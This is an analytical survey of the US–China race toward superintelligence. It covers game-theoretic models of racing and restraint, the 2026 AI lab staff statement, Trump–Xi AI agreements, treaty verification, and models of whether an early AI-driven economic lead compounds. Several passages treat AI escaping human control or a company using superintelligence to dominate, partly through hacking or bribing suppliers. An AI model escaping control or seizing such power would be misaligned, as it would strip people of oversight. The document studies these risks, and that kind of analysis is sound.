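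Nuclear powers deter each other because each has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could take that ability away. China and Russia would then have strong reasons to stop an American project before it succeeded, and they could try without starting a full nuclear war. They might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and hope that Washington would not risk its own cities by escalating.

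Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without much risk of war, and find a problem with each. If its rivals did not realise what superintelligence could do, the state would have nobody to race against. It could not race in secret, because the project would use too much electricity and too many chips and researchers to hide. If its rivals did not attack because they expected to win themselves, the race would have to be very close, and nobody would have the spare months that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to spend on safety.

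If spies can steal the leader's model, rivals keep up and the leader gains little by racing. Better security could prevent the theft, but rivals may then conclude that only force will work.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They argue that if the assumptions behind racing are right, losing control of AI would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's too. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast for one state to get that far ahead of every other, which would leave little time to check whether methods that controlled one system still worked on the next. A race also tempts governments to move researchers from safety to making AI more capable.

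The danger at home is that a few people, such as a company's executives or a group of security officials, would control something stronger than the rest of the state, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman doubt that superintelligence is compatible with liberal democracy. But if they are right, a slow and careful project would threaten democracy too. Racing adds to the danger mainly by making the project secret and leaving less time to design checks on the people in charge.

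Even if racing is very dangerous, holding back could be worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government that cared only about national survival would take the 10% risk. It would hold back only if the 20% fell below 10%, so the case against racing depends on whether an agreement could lower it that far.

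### If the advantage is smaller than assumed

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead expect less than total military dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept that their argument depends on a large and sudden advantage. If AI improved armed forces gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. They think a leader is unlikely to pull away slowly until its lead becomes decisive, because rivals would see it coming and have years to copy or interfere. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the usual American goal of a general technological lead, which a country can pursue without such a race.

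Suppose AI would make the leading state's armed forces 30% more effective instead of unbeatable. China would be very unlikely to bomb data centres in Virginia to prevent that, so the risk of war would fall steeply. The risk from losing control of AI would fall less, because an AI could cause a disaster without being able to defeat an army. The threat to democracy would shrink but remain, since a government could watch its citizens with much weaker AI.

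A 30% advantage would still be worth having. But a moderate lead can be worth racing for without being worth going to war over, so governments would have to weigh the costs and benefits. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong case against a crash programme to build superintelligence, but a weaker one against trying to stay a year ahead.

Even then, a mistaken belief that AI would settle the contest could start a war, as Pavel and colleagues warn.

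### Three doctrines about advanced AI

People who oppose racing often disagree about what AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The last column of the table is an inference from the paper's descriptions of these groups.

| Doctrine | What advanced AI does | Who ends up in charge | What winning a race would bring |
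|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominance** | Overwhelms every rival's defences | Whoever builds superintelligence first | Possibly lasting control of the world |
| **Extinction** | Becomes just as powerful, but escapes human control | No human being | Disaster, whoever wins |
| **Replacement** | Takes over some or most human work | Existing states, much as now | A commercial and scientific advantage |

Proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it. The replacement doctrine covers views ranging from partial automation to an economy in which people take part only as owners and consumers, but its proponents expect neither military dominance by one state nor human extinction. Ding's account of how technologies spread fits within this doctrine.

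*The Manhattan Trap* doesn't belong to any of the three. It accepts the dominance doctrine's central premise for the sake of argument and treats the extinction doctrine's main prediction as a risk. A reader who thinks humans will probably keep control could still find the argument convincing because of the danger of war.

Someone who holds the replacement doctrine would also oppose a crash programme, because it would waste money. But they would give up very little to stop China from running one, while someone who expects extinction would give up almost anything. Opponents of racing can therefore agree about American policy but disagree completely about a treaty. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between doctrines. Amodei, for example, wants both a lead and a slowdown.

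### The race as a game

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that the argument "If we don't build it, they will" treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. In the coordination game that Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

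Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, show when each description is right. In their model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of getting it second.
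- c is the cost that both countries bear, in added risk of catastrophe, if either of them accelerates.
- x is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from ½ to 1 − x, so before counting the added risk it gains

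G = (½ − x)(A − B)

If G is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If G is less than c, it is a coordination game.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, so G is 20. The last two columns of this table differ only in the shared cost, and each lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| United States | China | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
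| Holds back | Holds back | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 70, 30 | 50, 10 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 30, 70 | 10, 50 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When the shared cost is 10 and China holds back, the United States gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If China accelerates, those payoffs fall to 50 and 30. The United States should therefore accelerate whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. When the shared cost is 30, accelerating while China holds back brings the United States only 50, so it would rather hold back too. But it would still accelerate if it expected China to.

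The same payoffs determine how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. Compared with accelerating, holding back leaves the country better off by c − G if the rival also holds back, and worse off by G if the rival accelerates. Holding back is therefore the better bet when the chance that the rival holds back is above G/c. This threshold is 67% when c is 30, and 20% when c is 100. When c is 10 it is 200%, so no amount of trust is enough.

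Katzke and Futerman assume a more frightening race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Their optimism about cooperation comes from these payoffs. A leader confident of controlling superintelligence would value racing alone at far more than 2.

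Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which is doubtful. If Washington thought the shared cost was 10 and Beijing thought it was 100, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did. Beijing would expect this and accelerate as well, despite its fears, so one unworried government is enough to cause a race.

The model also leaves out the option of not building AGI. The shared harm in the game is the extra danger from rushing, so the game is of little use to someone who thinks that even careful development would end in catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues mention other omissions, including companies, third countries, and the possibility that coming second is better because a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes.

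They also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then stable if

h/(1 − h) × (G − c) < C − F

Here h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, C is what a country earns until then if both hold back, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With G at 20 and c at 10, C has to exceed F by about 1 point for an agreement to hold if h is 10%, and by 10 points if h is 50%. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems far away. But companies that accelerate usually have better products to sell, so F may well be larger than C.

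A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its single-round game between the United States and China, cooperation brings the most growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other.

### The AI companies' own staff

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

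The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, and that his company helped shape the statement's wording. The statement had 1,324 signatures within days, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

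According to a count quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signatories were a small but unusually senior minority. Signing also committed them to little, since the statement only asks for preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the statement played down the danger and that security measures and oversight would be useless against machines that could improve themselves.

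The statement is better evidence about the structure of the race than about the size of the danger. People inside competing companies say they feel unable to slow down alone and might want to slow down together. That fits both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, because in both the players prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. To tell the two apart, we would have to know what each company would do if it were sure the others had slowed down.

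OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In a September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly website, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development.

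### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On AI, Trump said only that they had discussed possible guardrails.

Just before the September summit in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). At the White House, however, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

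The summit produced some agreements on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments announced no limits on AI development. Days later, Trump rejected joint work on AI, saying it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

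Trump told NBC that when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same trip he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The most specific commitment concerns weapons. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports other safeguards in the agreement but no way of checking compliance. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human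 control and coordinate against its security risks.

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over export controls was still unresolved afterwards. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

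None of these agreements restrains the race, because each country can still train whatever AI systems it likes as fast as it can. A hotline may stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and the promise about military operations limits how armed forces use AI rather than how quickly companies improve it. The meetings might still matter if they build enough trust for a more demanding agreement later.

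### Whether restraint can be verified

Defenders of racing reply that nobody could verify a promise to hold back, so a side that kept its word would fall behind one that cheated. RAND's "Corked Bottle" scenario, in which both powers cheat, illustrates this fear.

Katzke and Futerman answer that cheating looks attractive mainly to people who assume a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, a state that expects its rival to comply has no reason to cheat. Inspectors could miss some violations as long as they made compliance likely enough, and the worse a race would be, the less likely compliance would have to be. This answer depends on the claim that both governments fear a race that much.

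Inspection can also reduce the gain from cheating. In the example where the shared cost is 10, suppose inspectors would catch a cheat early enough for the other country to speed up too, raising that country's chance of getting AGI first from 25% to perhaps 40%. The gain from cheating would then fall from 20 to 8, which is less than the shared cost, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

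It is harder to say how well inspection would work. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is easiest when the forbidden technology looks different from civilian technology and is not already in use throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further evidence.

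A superintelligence project may be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI work. Companies serve customers and develop their next models on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer office workers' questions or to train a new model. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing, and that could expose the secrets that governments most want to protect.

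A limit on computing power would also weaken with time. The compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a treaty would have to cut its limit to an eighth of the original within two years to keep blocking the same systems. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

They expect little need for formal enforcement, because the fear of war would discourage cheating. But that fear depends on the possibility that a state would attack a rival that cheated, so the treaty would rely on the danger it was meant to remove. The threat could still be useful if it were clear enough that no state tested it.

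A treaty would also affect the United States and China differently. If both stopped today, the United States would keep its lead of several months, and China would have to accept second place while American export controls stayed in force. If the treaty lifted those controls, American hawks would say that Washington had helped China catch up in return for a treaty. Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than inspection technology, and the full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

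## Whether an early economic lead grows or fades

A government has less reason to race for AGI, or to fear a rival that does, if early leads fade. Most past leads faded, because other countries copied the technology. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a lead in AI could instead grow until one country produced more than 99% of the world's output. Such a country would have a decisive strategic advantage, and it could get there without attacking anyone. Davidson does not address whether others would attack it first, and he treats his conclusions as tentative.

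### How a fixed head start becomes a widening gap

When two economies grow by the same percentage each year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once robots can do physical work too. As in an industrial explosion, a country could then spend its output on machines that produced more output, and its growth would become superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself would keep rising. He illustrates this with a formula for each country's output:

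Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k sets how strongly size adds to growth. An economy with output Y grows at a rate of kY, so one twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
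|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

By year 40 the leader is growing at 10% a year and the follower at 1.7%. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth until some resource runs out.

The follower reaches an output of 2 in year 50, so it is always fifty years behind the leader, but the same fifty years make a larger difference in output as growth speeds up. A footnote in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives a less extreme example. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

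A lead in AI is likely to be much shorter than 14 years. The next table is based on the same reasoning, but for the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. It shows how many times larger the leader's economy would be than that of an otherwise equal rival.

| World output doubles every | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 2 |
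| 1 year | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 16 | 256 |

A lead of a year or two would bring economic dominance only if economies were doubling within months, and even an industrial explosion might take years to reach that rate.

People who work on poverty worry about the same arithmetic. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. In its central scenario, rich economies automate over 15 years and reach growth of about 18% a year, while poor countries follow ten years behind. Poor countries end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay, since ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income by 5.2.

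Coefficient Giving also considers what might happen afterwards. If growth stays at 18% everywhere, the gap stays fivefold, because a fixed delay widens the gap only while growth accelerates. If AI's boost to growth is temporary, the followers still have it after the leaders slow down, and the gap closes.

### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries that trade with each other grow together. A country producing a quarter of the world's output could not outgrow the rest by cutting off trade, because the others could trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must already produce more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow everyone else. A country with a quarter would also struggle to reach half by bargaining for better terms, because refusing to trade would hurt it more than the others.

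AI might raise one country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Davidson. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from a quarter to nearly three quarters. The same growth would take China from a fifth to two thirds. To pass half, starting from the 2026 output shares, the United States would have to grow about threefold relative to the rest of the world at market exchange rates, or nearly sixfold at purchasing power parity. China would have to grow about fivefold at market exchange rates, or about fourfold at purchasing power parity.

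Britain is a weak precedent for the United States outgrowing the rest of the world. Britain's share could rise eightfold only because it started with less than an eighth of the world economy, and it never produced half of the world's output. A small country can multiply its share without much reducing the shares of others, but the United States would have to grow much faster than almost every other country at once.

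A bloc of states might start with a majority of world output. Davidson says the United States and its allies have one. They do at market exchange rates (57%), but not at purchasing power parity, which is the better measure for a bloc that plans to cut itself off from the rest of the world.

A small majority would also take a long time to become dominance. It follows from Davidson's formula that once the leader's output has grown m-fold, the ratio between the two sides is 1 + m(r − 1), where r is the ratio they started with. The leader must grow this much before it produces 99% of world output:

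| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2,400-fold |
| 57% | 300-fold |
| 67% | 98-fold |
| 73% | 59-fold |

A bloc with 51% might run into physical limits before it got there, and the other 49% would have plenty of warning.

### Self-sufficiency and precedent

No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt both sides. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that preserved its lead. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, which he thinks is more plausible than making such a threat.

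This reply holds only if both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose the United States had 60% of world output, and a break cut American output to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only to two thirds. The American share would drop to 43%, and the rest of the world would then be on course to win. The leader in AI could easily lose more, because advanced chips have the most complicated supply chain of any product.

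Davidson also argues that a country might accept a large loss if growth would soon make up for it. At 3% growth, an economy that shrank to a third of its size would need 37 years to recover. If output doubled every year, it would need 19 months, and if output doubled every week, it would need 11 days. Faster growth therefore shortens the recovery from the losses of self-sufficiency, but a government would have to accept those losses before it knew how fast growth would become.

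One objection is that a bloc that outgrows the rest of the world sets a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

He gives four reasons they might join anyway. They might take the risk, as plotters do in a coup, or use AI to make promises that nobody could break. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together, and if the leader were a single country, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons most convincing.

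Shared ideology seems less reliable for the existing bloc. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produce 32% of world output, more than half of the wider bloc's 57%. By Davidson's logic, these four could later drop Europe, Canada and Australia from the bloc and outgrow them. European governments that have already lost access to an American model would have reason to ask for guarantees.

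Davidson worries most about another objection, that followers would copy the leader's technology. He thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

### Resources in space

A country could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might double its output about thirty times, a billionfold increase, if it did not run out of materials.

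It is unclear whether this would make a leading country more dominant. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries realised what was at stake. Davidson thinks the first mover could have an advantage, or the winner could take nearly everything, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

His stronger point is that resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has better technology than everyone else and produces 90% of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of what technology can do, and the others catch up. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, catching up in technology does not help the others much, because only 10% of the energy is left for them.

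### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow everyone else, but finds it "strikingly plausible" that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's compute. It would then need to acquire more factories and machines than the rest of the world combined before losing that monopoly.

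He puts the world's physical capital at $400 trillion, or four times an annual output of about $100 trillion. Suppose the company buys $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If that capital can double itself every month, then:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The company would finish with more than half. World output has since risen to about $124 trillion, so the same method now gives nearly $500 trillion, and the company would only barely exceed half. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world builds nothing in the meantime.

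Monthly doubling is much faster than the yearly doubling Davidson expects soon after AGI. At one doubling a year, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because by then the company might have gone through an intelligence explosion and have AI far beyond AGI. The company would still need its government not to intervene while it built up industry that could make weapons.

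Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson is too cautious. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that a company with superintelligence could sell software, drugs and films, and spend the money on materials and labour to build a robot economy. He thinks even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it got superintelligence six months before anyone else. But he withdrew one version of this example, in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's compute, because he thought the United States would soon catch up.

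Davidson replied that existing companies might demand much of the profit. ASML, for instance, could refuse to work with the leader and wait six months to work with its rival instead. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it, or bribing its suppliers and staff. Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for the leader. The two mainly disagree about how soon factories could reach a doubling time of three months, and nobody has evidence about that.

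### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Tobias Sytsma of RAND developed a model in 2026 to find out when a lead becomes a decisive economic advantage. Its two blocs, a leader and a follower, differ mainly in how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

A gap between the leader and the follower in one area can widen the others. Companies find more uses for better AI, and using it more widely teaches them how to improve it. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. But each gap also tends to close as the follower copies and invests. The model gives the leader an initial advantage that lasts from 3 to 24 months, then tracks whether the gaps shrink or widen after it fades.

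The outcome depends on six numbers, written here with the closing rates as positive:

- β is how strongly a lead in deployment widens the gap in technology.
- ρ is how strongly a lead in technology widens the gap in deployment.
- μ is how strongly a lead in income widens the gap in hardware.
- a, b and d are the rates at which the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware close when nothing feeds them. A rate of 0.14 would halve a gap in about five years.

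If hardware is plentiful, a lead grows without an intelligence explosion when

βρ > ab

RAND calls this the development flywheel. The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. If hardware is scarce, a bloc can deploy only as much AI as it has hardware to run, and the condition becomes

βμ > a(d − μ)

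Here the leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware, runs more AI on it, learns from doing so, and earns still more. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, because the follower can't afford enough of them.

RAND illustrates the model with several cases. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls. The "development flywheel" has strong feedback between technology and deployment, and the "stable gap" has moderate feedback. Putting RAND's numbers for these three cases into the two conditions gives:

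| Case | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Scaling wall** | 0.05 × 0.1 is less than 0.25 × 0.25: closes | 0.05 × 0.01 is less than 0.25 × 0.24: closes |
| **Stable gap** | 0.2 × 0.4 is more than 0.15 × 0.15: widens | 0.2 × 0.05 is less than 0.15 × 0.10: closes |
| **Development flywheel** | 0.9 × 0.9 is more than 0.2 × 0.2: widens | 0.9 × 0.1 is more than 0.2 × 0.1: widens |

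RAND measures gaps between economies in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, a twofold lead becomes fourfold. Its equations imply that the stable gap halves about every 32 years while hardware is scarce, which looks like stability on a 20-year chart. If hardware became plentiful, the same economies would start to diverge. The flywheel's gap doubles about every four and a half years with scarce hardware and about once a year with plentiful hardware.

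A β of 0.9 is a very strong assumption. It means a leader deploying 2.7 times as much AI as its rival would improve its technology about 2.5 times as much over a year from deployment experience alone. RAND says there is no empirical precedent for β or ρ, so the cases show only what would follow if such values were realistic.

### What RAND's simulations found

Because so much is unknown, RAND ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 20% of the runs. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. A hundredfold gap means the leader's growth rate exceeded the follower's by about 26 percentage points a year for two decades.

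An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached it through hardware and two through the flywheel. In RAND's newsletter, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges RAND chose and are not probabilities. In the model, an intelligence explosion means that a lead in technology widens by itself instead of closing. RAND draws the parameter that controls this from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Any positive value makes the blocs diverge, so the choice of range alone makes about five eighths of the runs diverge.

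The positive end of the range rests on rough assumptions. RAND starts from an estimate that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling compute every six months, and assumes that automated research would make this progress four times faster. It then assumes, "for simplicity", that half of the software progress matters to the wider technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. That gives 0.53, which RAND rounds down to 0.5.

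If we split the runs by this parameter, the results look very different:

| | Approximate number of runs | Reached a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| With an intelligence explosion | 2,500 | 1,942 (78%) |
| Without one | 1,500 | 82 (5%) |

If RAND had drawn the parameter from −0.30 to 0.10 instead, only a quarter of the runs would have had an intelligence explosion. The share of all runs reaching a hundredfold gap would have fallen from about half to less than a quarter, even if runs with an explosion had reached that gap as often as before. The simulations therefore support the claim that if an intelligence explosion were confined to one bloc, it would probably produce an enormous economic gap, but they provide little evidence about how likely an explosion is.

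More than a quarter of the runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. In these runs, the leader's income in year 20 averages only 1.3 times the follower's. RAND counts them as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still widening. But a 30% lead after two decades would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in growth, and the follower would have many years to change course.

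If β, ρ, a and b are drawn independently from RAND's ranges, about six in seven of the runs without an intelligence explosion satisfy βρ > ab, the condition for the flywheel. Most of these runs still don't end in dominance through the flywheel, because hardware runs short as deployment grows. Whether chips and power stay scarce therefore matters more in the model than how fast companies learn from using AI.

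A longer head start also widens the gap. At the top of RAND's range, a leader with a 24-month advantage could be about seven times ahead in technology, and similarly far ahead in deployment and hardware, even without feedback. Lengthening the advantage from 3 months to 24 hardly changed how many runs converged, but when investment responded quickly, it raised the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%.

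RAND lists other limiting assumptions in the model: AGI can perfectly replace human labour, its makers keep control of it, the feedback stays equally strong however wide the gap becomes, and the blocs do not trade goods. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, some of the runaway leads would level off, though possibly at a very high ratio.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) uses a different kind of model, which simulates many separate economic actors in China and the United States. In the simulation, the United States keeps its lead while AI assists people, but China gains ground once AI systems produce things independently, because its AI agents multiply and improve quickly. An early leader could lose its place when the source of growth changes, a possibility that RAND's model excludes because its parameters are fixed.

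### Why late intervention does little in the model

RAND also tested two policies a follower could adopt after the leader's income had reached five times its own. The first, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. The second, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other markets so that it learns less from deployment. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in runs where that gap would otherwise have occurred.

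| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed against an intelligence explosion, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but even then strong denial worked only about a quarter of the time.

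These policies are also weak because of how RAND modeled them. Strong denial lowers the self-improvement parameter by 0.06. That parameter can be as high as 0.50 in runs with an intelligence explosion, so in most of them it stays positive and the lead continues to reinforce itself. A policy that halved the parameter might have gained more time, and an agreement that stopped automated research would have removed the feedback.

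RAND concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its intensity. Its results support this better for an intelligence explosion than for slower kinds of dominance, where strong denial worked almost as well late as early and weak denial often failed. A country with a fifth of its rival's income probably could not deny the rival anything unless it or its allies controlled something the rival could not replace.

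### The economists' case against explosive growth

Davidson's argument requires growth to accelerate enormously, and most economists doubt that it will. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" will limit the acceleration. They treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so a human bottleneck like the one Demirer and colleagues measured in software holds back the whole economy.

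Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of American output, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by 2%. Cognitive work that AI might automate could be a third of output. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth.

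The result is sensitive to σ. For the same third of the economy, the gain is 50% if σ is 0.5 and almost 240% if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1, the gain is infinite, because enough of one thing can then make up for a shortage of anything else.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks, including research. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same task, and that most past productivity growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

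If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with no acceleration. But if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

The estimates are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the advantage of machines over people in private business could be as little as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6.

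Both of their scenarios make a short lead less valuable than Davidson's does. A two-year lead is worth 5% of output at 2.5% growth and 21% at 10% growth. A country would gain far more by automating faster than its rival for a long time, as Ding's account implies. If one economy grew at 10% and the other at 2.5%, the first would double in size relative to the second about every ten years.

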